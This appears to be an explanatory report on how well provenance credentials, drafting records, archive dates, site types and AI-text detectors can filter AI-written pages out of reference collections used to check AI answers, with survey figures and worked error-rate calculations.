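Publishers may also delete useful information for good reasons. Credentials can reveal where and when someone took a photograph, which might endanger a source. Since few tools can yet redact such details, IPTC recommends that news publishers remove all earlier credentials and add a new one containing only what they are willing to attest to. This would also delete any record a writing tool had made of AI use in the draft, unless the publisher repeated it in the new credential.

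### Uptake and known failures

In February 2026, C2PA announced that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of content credentials. This total covers every kind of media, and there is no published count of publishers that sign text.

IPTC's July 2026 list of organisations using credentials contains no publisher that signs its articles. France Télévisions signs the video of its daily news broadcast, and IPTC signs the images in its blog posts. The other examples are cameras, phones, image and video software, social media platforms and AI companies. The list is not exhaustive, but it suggests that signed news text is still rare.

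IPTC's list of verified publishers is a little closer to what a filter needs. IPTC has added Agence France-Presse, Deutsche Welle, France Télévisions and RTÉ, among others, and the BBC and CBC/Radio-Canada took part in the first trial. But a listing shows only that IPTC has verified the publisher's identity, not that the publisher signs its articles.

So few pages are signed that a filter requiring credentials would leave almost nothing to check against. It might not reduce the share of pages with AI text either. Suppose that in the earlier collection of 7,600 human-written pages and 2,400 with AI text, 1% of each group has a trusted credential declaring no AI use. The filter would admit 76 human pages and 24 AI pages, leaving the AI share at 24%. If only 0.1% of the AI pages had such a credential, the share would fall to about 3%. The benefit depends on whether signers are more honest about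 AI than other publishers, which nobody has measured.

Evidence on whether platforms keep credentials comes mainly from images and video. LinkedIn shows an icon on images with valid credentials but removes the credential from the copy it displays, so a reader can't check that copy independently. TikTok reads credentials in uploaded files and uses them to label AI-generated content. Publishing systems and the networks that deliver web pages may also strip credentials, although publishers can configure many of them not to.

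In the best-known failure of a signing device, a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode of Nikon's Z6 III in September 2025 to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended its credential service and revoked the certificates it had issued. Publishing software could have a similar flaw if it signed whatever someone pasted into it and recorded the text as a person's work.

A thief with a newspaper's signing keys could produce false articles that pass every check. Revoking the certificates would stop new forgeries from passing. But C2PA validation depends on whether a certificate was valid at the time of signing, so forgeries time-stamped before the revocation could still pass.

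IPTC reports that recent versions of the standard have fixed security problems in earlier ones. Independent security researchers say the current version is still not secure enough, and advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence.

### Certificates and drafting records

Some organisations certify human authorship directly. The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, lets authors put a "Human Authored" mark on their books if they declare that a person wrote the text. An author who signs a false declaration risks legal trouble and embarrassment, which gives the mark some value. But the mark still depends on the author's honesty, just as a newspaper's credential depends on the honesty of its reporters.

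Unlike a declaration, a drafting record offers evidence of how a text was written. Google Docs keeps earlier versions of a document, and Grammarly's Authorship tool records which parts a writer typed, pasted or generated with AI. If an article grew over three weeks, with deleted paragraphs and rearranged arguments, a person probably wrote it. If 800 finished words appeared at once, an editor has a reason to ask where they came from, though the writer may have written them in another program and pasted them in.

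The obvious way to fake a drafting record is to retype a chatbot's answer. Some programs type a prepared text automatically, with pauses and mistakes. A long record with substantial revisions is harder to fake, but AI could help fake that too.

Drafting records also show more about wording than about ideas. If a reporter read a chatbot's account and then wrote the bridge story from memory, the record would correctly show that a person composed every sentence, but not that the chatbot supplied the facts. Interview notes, spreadsheets and chat logs would be better evidence of where the facts came from.

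A publisher could add a drafting record to a C2PA credential as a custom assertion. The signature would show that nobody had changed the record since it was signed, but not that the record was genuine. Most web pages have neither a credential nor a drafting record, so these methods are more useful to an editor who can question the writer than to an automated filter.

### Copies from before ChatGPT

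For older text, the date can be better evidence than any signature. If an archive saved a page before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, a person almost certainly wrote the text. There are exceptions, because companies were already selling GPT-3 text for marketing, news agencies had generated financial reports from templates for years, and machine translation was common.

The strength of this evidence depends on who supplied the date.

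| Date | Supplied by | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date in a page's code | The website | Only that the site gives this date |
| Capture date in an archive | The archive | The saved text was online by then |
| Time-stamp on a credential | A time-stamping service | The signed record existed by then |

A website can give a new article an old date or update an old article without changing its date. For example, an editor could add an AI-written summary to a story from 2019. The filter should therefore read the archived copy, not the current page.

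Many web pages don't have a publication date that software can read. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026. Only about 10% to 15% of the pages in each sample had a date field in their code. A filter that required an early date in that field would reject at least 85% of pages, however old they were. Pew also warns that dated pages are not a random sample of the web.

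Archives avoid this problem because they record when they saved each page. Every page in a snapshot from October 2022 was online by then, whether or not it has a publication date. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, but Pew notes that it probably underrepresents sites with paywalls or logins. That could exclude many newspapers and scientific journals.

A credential added to an old article cannot prove when the article was first published. A time-stamp added today to a story from 2019 would prove only that the story existed today, so a checker would still need an archived copy to show that it was older.

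Readers also can't use old pages to check claims about later events. For example, no page from before November 2022 could confirm or refute Perplexity's report of a Google ranking update in September 2025. Old pages can even make a correct answer look wrong, since a page from early 2022 would list Elizabeth II as Britain's monarch.

For a question about history or basic science, a filter that accepts only old copies could still yield a useful collection. Nearly all of the copies would be human-written, but they might not be independent of the AI system being tested. Developers often train language models on Common Crawl's archive, so the system may have learned a mistake from the same page that a checker later uses to confirm it.

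## Surveys of the web, the press and cited sources

Archived pages from before ChatGPT don't cover recent events, so a checker often has to use newer ones. Estimates of the share of newer pages that contain AI text range from about 9% to 35%, mainly because researchers studied different collections and defined AI text differently.

### Pages that AI search engines cite

The 16% that Allaham and Diakopoulos reported in May 2026 is probably the most relevant figure for a reference filter, because it covers pages that AI systems cited in their answers. They used 432 questions about politics and health that people had asked AI search engines in 2025, and 280 about the environment that people had asked a climate chatbot in 2023. All 712 were in English, and none focused on a country other than the United States. A program entered each question into the public websites of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini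 and Perplexity and collected the links in the answers.

The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and Pangram labelled 3,056 of those "Highly Likely AI" or "Likely AI". The researchers did not count another 283 pages labelled "Possibly AI". They examined 200 of the flagged pages by hand and found that none disclosed any use of AI.

The search engines differed widely. Pangram flagged 27.8% of Copilot's sources, compared with 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

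The differences between topics were smaller. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's own percentages, health had the highest share of AI-generated sources, at 16.3%, followed by the environment at 13.3% and politics at 11.1%, although they describe the environment as the topic with the most. These percentages are rough because the totals include pages that Pangram never checked and because flagged pages seem to be counted once for each search engine that cited them.

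The researchers also tested Pangram on texts of known or suspected origin:

- It flagged none of 200 human-written texts from before 2022, split equally between research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news. With a sample this small, the true false positive rate (FPR) could still be as high as 1.5%.
- It caught all 200 texts that the researchers generated with three recent language models.
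- It missed 33 of 105 articles (31.4%) from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text.

The last test is the closest to a filter's real use, but people may have written some of the 105 articles. The actual false negative rate (FNR) for such websites could therefore be lower than 31.4%.

### How to correct a flag rate

A flag rate includes some human-written pages and leaves out some AI-written ones. If the detector's error rates are known, it is possible to work backwards to the prevalence, the true share of AI text. The flagged pages are the AI pages that the detector caught plus the human pages that it wrongly flagged:

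flag rate = prevalence × (1 − FNR) + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate − FPR) / (1 − FNR − FPR)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. Suppose a detector with an FPR of 1% and an FNR of 40% flags 10% of a collection. The prevalence is then 0.09/0.59, or about 15%. A collection of 10,000 pages would have about 1,525 AI pages. The detector catches 915 of them and wrongly flags 85 of the 8,475 human pages, for a total of 1,000 flagged pages.

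The answer depends heavily on the error rates. The table shows the prevalence for the same 10% flag rate under different assumptions.

| FNR | Prevalence if the FPR is 1% | Prevalence if the FPR is 4.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 11.4% | 7.3% |
| 40% | 15.3% | 9.9% |
| 60% | 23.1% | 15.5% |

A flag rate can therefore be higher or lower than the true prevalence, depending on whether false positives or false negatives are more common. If the flag rate is lower than the assumed false positive rate, the formula gives a negative prevalence. Either the assumed rate is too high for that collection or chance has distorted a small sample.

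If Pangram flagged no human-written pages but missed 31.4% of AI pages, the true AI share of the cited pages would be about 23% rather than 16%. If it also missed no AI pages, as in the test on newly generated texts, the share would be 16%. The true share is probably between these figures, but it could be higher because the audit may have missed more than 31.4% of the AI text. The researchers left out "Possibly AI" pages in the audit, whereas they counted most "mixed" verdicts as AI in the test on suspected AI websites.

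### Five million web pages

Visokay and colleagues built this kind of correction into a much larger survey, published in October 2026. They studied 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, dating from January 2019 to August 2026, in four steps:

1. They sampled websites from each snapshot, making sure to include enough of the most heavily linked ones, and then picked random pages from each site. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text.
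2. They ran a free version of Pangram's detector, Open Pangram, on every page. They also ran the predictability detector Binoculars on pages in English or partly in English.
3. They estimated the detectors' FPRs from 30 snapshots taken before 2022, and their FNRs from collections of texts labelled as AI-written.
4. They combined these results in a statistical model and weighted the pages to match the make-up of the whole archive.

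An estimated 23.6% of eligible pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

The old snapshots showed that Open Pangram makes many more false positives on real web pages than on standard test sets. The researchers had set its English threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on a test set, but it flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The false positives often came from the same websites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to repeated menus or templates.

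These flags could have been early AI text, so the researchers ran the commercial detector Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged only two, neither among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged. This is strong evidence that nearly all of Open Pangram's early flags were mistakes.

#### How certain the 23.6% is

The researchers give a range of 22.9% to 24.4%, assuming their model is right. The old snapshots, like any control archive, can't be used to measure today's FPR. If the flag rate rises, either AI text has become more common or the detector has started to flag more human text, and the flags alone aren't enough to tell which.

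The main model allows each detector's error rates to change once, after 2021. Versions that kept this assumption but changed other details gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%, while a version with constant error rates gave 27.7%. In a small pilot that let the false positive rate drift continuously, the estimate for the latest snapshots fell to between 9% and 22%. That version fitted the pilot data about equally well, but it implied that AI text had recently become less common, which seems unlikely given how quickly AI use has grown.

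In recent snapshots, Binoculars, the second detector, flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. The researchers conclude that Binoculars misses most AI text on web pages, so their estimate relies almost entirely on Open Pangram. The estimate for pages with no English is the least certain because it comes from Open Pangram alone. It is 17.0% in the main model and ranges from 13.3% to 18.4% across the versions that allow for changing error rates.

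### Why Pew's figure is lower

Pew Research Center also used Common Crawl and Open Pangram, but found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of pages in July 2026. The two surveys differ in three main ways.

Pew sampled only English pages, while Visokay and colleagues included all languages. This makes the gap harder to explain, because Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English pages contained AI text. However, they excluded pages with little text, which make up a large part of the archive. They calculate that Open Pangram would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages if they had included every page and had not extracted the main text. That would explain much of the gap, though it is still more than Pew's 10%.

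Pew counted pages that Open Pangram scored at 0.2 or higher, a threshold it chose to match the results of the commercial detector Pangram 3.3. About 1% of pages from before ChatGPT reached that score, while Visokay and colleagues' settings flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022. Pew's approach therefore flagged less human text but probably also missed more AI text.

Pew reports a flag rate without adjusting it for errors. If the false positive rate were 1% and the false negative rate were 40%, adjusting for them would raise Pew's 10% to about 15%. The 40% is only an illustration, because Pew did not measure the false negative rate at its threshold. On one standard test set, Open Pangram missed 28% of fully AI-written English texts at the threshold Visokay and colleagues used.

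Pew's other figure, 35%, covers only the few pages with a readable publication date after ChatGPT's release. These may come disproportionately from blogs and news sites, for example. If dated pages were typical, and the detector flagged 35% of new pages and 1% of old ones, an overall flag rate of 10% would mean that only about 26% of the July snapshot was newer than ChatGPT.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found the same percentage with a different method in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. They sampled English pages that the Internet Archive had saved for the first time between August 2022 and May 2025, and ran Pangram on the longest paragraph of each. By mid-2025, Pangram flagged about 35% as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

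The match between the two figures is less reassuring because the surveys cover different periods. Pew's 35% covers everything published from late 2022 to July 2026, including pages from 2023, when AI text was rarer. The figure from Dolezal and colleagues covers only pages that were new in 2025. If both surveys were measuring the same thing, the two shares should probably differ.

| Survey | Pages included | Corrected for errors? | Share with AI text |
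|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, at least 500 characters, August 2026 | Yes | 23.6% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, at least 500 characters, August 2026 | Yes | 32.8% |
| Pew | English, July 2026 | No | 10% |
| Pew | English, dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | No | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English, first archived around mid-2025, longest paragraph of at least 100 words | No | 35% |

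The best figure depends on the question. Someone checking a claim about last month's news will mostly find new pages, so the 35% is a better guide than the 10%. Someone researching the French Revolution can draw on many older pages.

### Why single pages remain uncertain

Estimating the share of AI text in a collection is often easier than telling whether a particular page is AI-written, because the estimate requires only the number of errors, not which pages they affect. In the example with a 10% flag rate, sampling 10,000 pages would give an estimated prevalence of 15.3%, plus or minus about one percentage point. But 610 of the 9,000 unflagged pages, or about one in 15, would be AI-written. A filter has to decide which pages to keep, and the formula can't identify these.

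Two detectors can flag about the same number of texts but disagree on many individual ones. Of the 105 articles from suspected AI websites, Pangram flagged 72 and GPTZero flagged 73, but they gave different verdicts on 19.

Pew ran both Open Pangram and Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 pages, and their verdicts matched on 96%. Most of the pages were human-written, so the detectors would often have agreed by chance. Pew also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 96% match and this kappa imply that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement. If both detectors flagged the same share of pages, that share was about 5.4%, and each passed more than a third of the pages the other flagged.

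The extra certainty about totals depends on having the right error rates. Chance errors shrink as the sample grows, but an incorrect false negative rate distorts the estimate just as much with five million pages as with 500, so the largest uncertainty in the survey by Visokay and colleagues comes from the detectors, not the number of pages.

### Newspapers

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% of them "AI-generated" and 3.9% "mixed", a total of 9.1%. Some of the researchers work for Pangram.

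The share varied with the newspaper and the subject:

| Articles | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Newspapers with a smaller circulation | 9.3% |
| Weather | 27.7% |
| Science and technology | 16.1% |
| Health | 11.7% |
| Crime, law and justice | 5.2% |
| Conflict and war | 4.3% |
| English | 8.0% |
| Other languages | 31.0% |

The high rates for science and health are more worrying for a checker than the rate for weather, because people often look up scientific and medical claims, and an AI-written forecast may just put official data into sentences.

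The language difference is the opposite of what Visokay and colleagues found on the web. Most of the flagged articles in other languages came from Spanish-language reporting in the United States, and the researchers suspect that bilingual outlets rely heavily on machine translation. To test whether translation itself causes false flags, they translated 300 English articles into 12 languages. The translations generally received lower AI scores than the originals, so translation alone probably doesn't explain the high rate.

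The researchers also report that 41% of the articles labelled AI-generated contained invented claims. These articles were 8.2 times more likely to contain such claims than those labelled human-written. By contrast, Dolezal and colleagues found no significant relationship between the amount of AI text on new web pages and the share of claims that human fact-checkers rejected. Their test compared monthly averages over less than three years, so it could easily have missed a difference between individual AI-written and human-written pages. The newspaper result is more relevant to a filter because it compares individual articles.

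### Books

For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram 3.3 on the full text of 14,419 self-published romance, fantasy, crime and other genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. It flagged more than a quarter of the text in 20% of the books, a smaller amount in another 17.1% and nothing in the remaining 62.9%.

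False positives may account for part of the middle group, because a long book gives a detector many chances to make a mistake. If a detector has a 0.04% chance of wrongly flagging each section of a human-written novel, it has about a 6% chance of flagging at least one section in 150. False positives affect the group with more than a quarter flagged much less.

Few people use romance novels to look up facts, and these figures don't show how many history books or medical guides are AI-written. But the survey suggests that AI text is less common among popular books. Among the top 5% of books by early sales, 10% had more than a quarter of their text flagged, half the share in the whole sample.

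### Scientific papers and Wikipedia

Karr and colleagues measured flag rates of 14.9% with Pangram and 8.9% with GPTZero on recent abstracts of scientific papers. These rates can be corrected with the same formula. Neither detector flagged any of the older original abstracts, so the FPR can be set to zero. The FNR depends on how authors used AI. The next table uses the rates at which the detectors missed AI versions of abstracts from 2013 to 2015.

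| Assumption about the AI abstracts | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| A model wrote them from the paper | 15% | 11% |
| A model polished an abstract by a person | 23% | 24% |

The two detectors give nearly the same answer if authors mainly used AI for polishing. This fits the idea that most AI prose in abstracts reports human findings. But the sample has only 336 recent abstracts from four fields, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

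A current figure for Wikipedia would be especially useful, because it was the most-cited website in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, with 1,189 citations. The study of Wikipedia that Visokay and colleagues list dates from 2024 and covers only newly created English articles, for which it gives a lower limit. The survey of web pages doesn't provide a figure for Wikipedia either, because the average for its most heavily linked group of websites combines Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, with hundreds of other domains.

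### Site type and link rank as filters

A checker could use the type of website as a coarse filter without examining the text. Visokay and colleagues found large differences between domain endings and between sites with different PageRank scores, which depend on how many other sites link to a site and how important those sites are.

The share of AI text was 11.6% on the most heavily linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked. The most linked group contains 0.001% of domains but 2.7% of the pages. The two least linked groups, which include small businesses such as a hair salon and a dog-walking service, account for nearly four-fifths of the growth in AI text since December 2021.

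For each choice of site, the odds formula gives the FNR that a detector with no false positives would need to reduce the AI share of the whole collection by the same amount.

| Pages kept | AI share | FNR of an equally effective detector |
|---|---|---|
| All | 23.6% | 100% |
| .org | 14.6% | 55% |
| Most heavily linked sites | 11.6% | 42% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 21% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 20% |

Link rank is a poor filter by this measure. Keeping only the top group would reject about 97% of the human-written pages, yet more than one in nine of the pages kept would still contain AI text. Choosing .gov or .edu pages works better, but together they made up only 2.7% of the English pages in the researchers' sample from before 2022. Accepting only those pages would exclude Wikipedia, most newspapers and many scientific journals.

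Differences in language, page length and link rank explain only part of why .gov and .edu sites have lower AI shares. After the researchers adjusted for these, the shares rose only slightly, to 7.5% for .gov and 7.0% for .edu. Pew found the same pattern, with flag rates of about 1% on .edu and .gov pages in 2026, 4.6% on .org and around 10% on .com.

Popular sites also had relatively few flagged pages among the sources that AI search engines cite. In the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, the 25 most-cited domains supplied 23.8% of all citations but only 2.9% of the flagged pages. Most flagged pages came from a very large number of rarely cited sites. The 35 domains with the most flagged pages accounted for less than a quarter of the total, so blocking a short list of sites would have little effect.

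A domain's reputation doesn't always apply to its individual pages. Reddit and PubMed Central were both among the domains with the most flagged pages. PubMed Central is a US government archive with a .gov address, but outside scientists write the biomedical papers it holds. A filter that excluded every .com site would lose newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, where Pangram flagged only 1.7% of articles.

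Site type is more useful as a first step before a detector. A detector that misses 10% of AI text and has no false positives would reduce the AI share from 23.6% to 3.0% in the whole collection, and from 5.8% to 0.6% in .gov pages. This assumes that the detector works equally well on both, which a checker would need to test. On English pages from before 2022, Open Pangram had a lower false positive rate on .gov and .edu than on .com, while Binoculars had a higher one.

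## Whether filtering makes references more independent of AI

A detector that misses 10% of AI text can cut the AI share of a collection from 24% to about 3%. The argument that the remaining pages are then a good check on an AI system has three premises:

- The filter can tell human-written pages from AI-written ones.
- Human-written pages do not inherit an AI system's errors.
- Agreement with a page that has not inherited those errors is evidence that the AI's answer is right.

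The estimates of residual contamination show that the first premise holds well for some kinds of AI text and poorly for others. Even where it holds, the conclusion follows only if the second premise is also true.

### A model of shared errors

Suppose an AI system and a reference both judge yes-or-no claims, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right about 81% of claims (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong about 1%, so they agree on 82%. When they agree, they are wrong 1.2% of the time (1/82), compared with 10% for the AI alone.

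A reference that copies the AI always agrees with it, so 10% of those agreements are wrong. If a share c of the references are copies,

share of agreements that are wrong = (0.1c + 0.01(1 − c)) / (c + 0.82(1 − c))

| References | Copies of the AI | Agreements that are wrong | AI errors that the reference contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0% | 1.2% | 90% |
| Unfiltered | 24% | 3.7% | 68% |
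| Filtered | 3% | 1.5% | 87% |

The filter recovers most of what the copies cost, but the result depends on several assumptions.

The 3.7% figure is close to a worst case for a collection with 24% AI text, because it was calculated as if every AI-written page copied the system under test. A page written by a different model would share only some of that system's errors.

Language models learn from human writing, so a popular misconception can appear both in a model's answers and in the pages used to check them. This shared error affects the check in the same way as one that people copied from a model, but a filter that removes AI text keeps all of these pages because people wrote them.

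**The checker picks pages at random.** Search engines may favour AI-written pages. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, when a third of the pages were AI-written, they made up 43% to 45% of the top ten results and more than half of the pages cited in answers.

Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, but two wrong names, dates or amounts may differ. If a question has ten equally likely wrong answers, only 0.1% of agreements with independent references are wrong. That share rises to 2.9% if 24% of the references are copies, and to 0.5% if 3% are. Copies therefore increase this share by a much larger factor for open-ended questions than for yes-or-no ones.

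The model also uses only one reference per claim. If three independent pages all agree with the AI, about one such agreement in 6,600 is wrong, but if all three rewrite a single independent page, the figure is one in 82, the same as for one reference. An origin filter cannot tell these two cases apart if people did the rewriting.

### People who repeat an AI's claims

A prose filter also keeps pages by people who repeat an AI's claims in their own words. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) gives the example of an article about the best film of all time whose author got the list of films from ChatGPT.

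Suppose 760 of the 7,600 human-written pages in a collection of 10,000 repeat the AI's claims in this way. The next table assumes that the filters don't wrongly reject any independent pages.

| Filter | Pages left | Share that repeats the AI | Agreements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 31.6% | 4.4% |
| Misses 10% of AI prose | 7,840 | 12.8% | 2.5% |
| Misses no AI prose | 7,600 | 10.0% | 2.3% |
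| Misses 10% of AI prose and 32% of retellings | 7,323 | 6.6% | 1.9% |

A perfect prose filter would do worse here than an imperfect one that also catches most retellings. The 32% figure comes from IdeaLens's results on 50 stories written from AI plans, so it may not apply to factual pages. The share of retellings is illustrative because nobody has measured it on the web.

### Trials on training data

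Most filtering trials concern the text used to train language models. Developers worry about model collapse, in which models trained on earlier models' output get worse and their text tends to lose rare material and become repetitive. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) tested whether a detector could prevent it.

They fine-tuned two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia articles. Each model wrote continuations of the articles, and they then trained a fresh copy of the original model on a mixture of human text and these continuations. They repeated this for nine generations. Their detector scored every training text. They drew training examples at random, giving texts with high AI scores a smaller chance of selection instead of discarding them.

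Without the detector, the models got worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Using the detector lowered their final perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) in all 12 settings, by 1.5% to 7.4% in 11 and by 25.7% in the other. When the mixture was half human and half AI, the method beat a perfect filter that removed all the AI text, but its training sets were about three times as large as the perfectly filtered ones, counting repeats, which may explain part of the gain. In two of the three mixtures tested with one SmolLM2 setting, the model's output resembled human writing 10% to 13% less with the detector than without it.

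The trial supports using detectors on training data, but it did not measure whether the models stated correct facts. Each training text is also only one of thousands that influence a model, while a checker may rely on a single page.

Other studies differ on how much AI text a training set can contain without harming the model. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1% AI text can stop a model from improving, far less than most filters would leave. But *Recycling the Web* (2025) reports better models after mixing web text with an equal amount of AI-rewritten web text. An origin filter would have removed those rewrites. They may help a model learn what the original pages contain, but they would give a checker no new evidence.

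Filters that look for low quality instead of AI origin have their own drawbacks. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that such filtering matters less as developers use more computing power, and that unfiltered web text could eventually give better results. However, this would take an enormous amount of computation, and the web text in the study dates from before 2023, when little of it was AI-written.

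*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined nonsense pages made by Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of generated text. A reproduction of the filters behind FineWeb, a public training dataset, let through 3.0% of the archived maze pages. The researchers also found one such page in FineWeb itself, which its language filter had rated as English with 98.5% confidence. They conclude that developers need to check either the content or its provenance.

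### Trials on retrieved pages

Experiments on retrieval are more relevant to references. Druck and Smith studied what happens when an AI system finds articles based on its own earlier answers. They gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic questions such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" along with pages that commercial AI systems had cited. They then turned a model's answer into an online article, added it to those pages or replaced them with it, and repeated the process.

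In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the answers collapsed, meaning that every answer in a round named the same things or said essentially the same thing. One article could be enough to start this. Among questions that compare named things, the share that had collapsed rose from about 3% to 22.8% after a single self-authored article replaced one of the five to ten references.

The researchers suggest filtering out AI-written references but did not test this. Their control runs, which had no self-authored articles, did not collapse, so a perfect filter should work, but an imperfect one would often fail. If 24% of pages are self-authored, a random set of ten has a 94% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.76¹⁰). If a filter cuts the share to 3%, the chance is still 26%.

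AI authorship by itself made little difference. The model cited 7.4% of the human-written references, 9.4% of the other AI-written references and 38.9% of the articles based on its own answers. The gap remained after allowing for quality. A filter that removes AI text would therefore discard many pages that have no special influence on the model, while any pages it missed that were based on the model's own answers would have a disproportionate effect. At these citation rates, such pages would receive about 14% of a collection's citations if they made up 3% of it. If citations reflect influence, the share of wrong agreements in the earlier model would be about 2.7% instead of 1.5%.

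The experiment measured variety rather than truth, and it excluded factual questions with one correct answer. The AI's preference for its own articles could still affect fact-checking, but the effect may be larger or smaller.

*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) tested filters on retrieved documents, but the filters targeted deliberately bad documents, not AI-written ones. They changed the rate of bad outcomes by about five percentage points at most. When half the documents were bad, a filter given the correct labels lowered the rate only from 11.0% to 8.7%. When a tenth were bad, the same filter raised it from 9.3% to 14.3%. A perfect filter should not do harm, so much of the variation is probably chance. The researchers ran each test three times on one small model.

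They also found that cleaning a collection may not clean the search results. In a collection where 60% of the documents were high quality, only 6% of the retrieved documents were. The low-quality documents used simple, confident language that matched the questions more closely.

None of these trials removed AI-written pages from a reference collection and then measured whether a checker caught more of an AI system's errors. The benefit calculated from the model of shared errors is therefore still untested.

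### How Wikipedia handles AI-written text

Wikipedia looks for signs of AI origin when deciding what to remove and checks the sources when deciding what may return. An administrator can delete an AI-generated article without the usual week-long discussion if it contains leftover chatbot phrases or fabricated citations, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles*. One example is a computer science article that cites research on beetles. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* lists "moreover" and promotional adjectives among the warning signs, but editors may not delete an article because of these signs alone.

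These conditions should rarely catch human writing, but anyone can avoid them by deleting the chatbot's phrases and checking the citations. A further rule is therefore based on an editor's whole record. According to Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, once someone has a known history of AI use, other editors may undo that person's changes without reviewing each one, and can propose deleting pages that the person wrote almost alone. This rule uses evidence from many texts, but it can remove good work along with the bad.

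Anyone can restore removed text to Wikipedia after revising its wording and checking that its sources are reliable and support it. For readers who use Wikipedia as a reference, this check matters more than the earlier judgement about whether a chatbot wrote the text, because it connects the claims to evidence from outside the chatbot.

### How archives and journals screen papers

arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, allows authors to use AI if they disclose it. As CERN Courier (2026) reports, it uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, but suspends authors for a year only on "incontrovertible evidence" that they failed to check a model's output. Invented references count, and so does a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. ETV Bharat (2026) adds that a moderator must flag the paper, a section chair must confirm the evidence, and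 the author can appeal.

arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says that screening tools have a short useful life because AI systems change and authors adapt. In October 2026, arXiv adopted a limit that needs no detector: each author may submit two papers a month. According to Gault (2026), monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363. Neither measure aims to keep out AI-written papers as such, so a paper's presence on arXiv says little about who wrote it.

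The AI conference NeurIPS took a stricter approach for its 2026 position papers, which argue for a point of view. Authors could use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The organisers ran Pangram on passages of about 100 words and scored each paper by the share of passages flagged (NeurIPS, 2026). They rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions, and asked authors for evidence about another 123. A score of 90% led to rejection, but 50% was enough if the authors had not declared any AI use.

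When the organisers tried the same method on ten papers written by ChatGPT, only seven scored at least 90%. Authors who appealed had to supply an earlier draft and show that AI had added no new substance to it. Unlike Pangram's score, this evidence helps show where a paper's ideas came from.

Authors' declarations of AI use are a poor substitute for screening. The American Association for Cancer Research found probable AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted to its journals in 2024. Price (2025) reports in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* that fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed their use of AI, although the publisher required it. The detector wrongly flagged 0.22% of 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT. But Evanko and Di Natale acknowledge in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* that they could not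 tell whether AI had written, translated or edited a text.

Ordinary editorial review already removes some AI text. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied 6,957 submissions to the journal *Organization Science*, whose editors rejected nearly all the heavily AI-written ones. The researchers used detector scores only to study trends, because they considered no detector fully reliable on single texts. The result suggests that human judgements of quality can exclude much of the AI text that an origin filter would, at least at a selective journal.

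### Detectors that make the same mistakes

An organisation might run two detectors and keep only the pages that both accept. This works best if they miss different texts. In the audit of AI search engines, Pangram missed 33 of 105 articles from websites suspected of publishing AI text, and GPTZero missed 32. They disagreed on 19 articles, so both must have missed 23. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 10.

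| Filter | AI text missed | AI share left from a collection with 24% |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram alone | 31% | 9.0% |
| Both, with the overlap observed | 22% | 6.5% |
| Both, if their misses were unrelated | 10% | 2.9% |

People may have written some of the 23 articles, in which case both detectors were right about those and the overlap is less worrying. The numbers still show that a second detector can add much less than its accuracy suggests.

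Some detectors were developed using other detectors. IdeaLens may repeat mistakes from its Pangram labels, and Pew matched its Open Pangram threshold to Pangram's commercial detector. When such detectors agree, the second result may add little evidence. No published test shows how often they make the same mistake.

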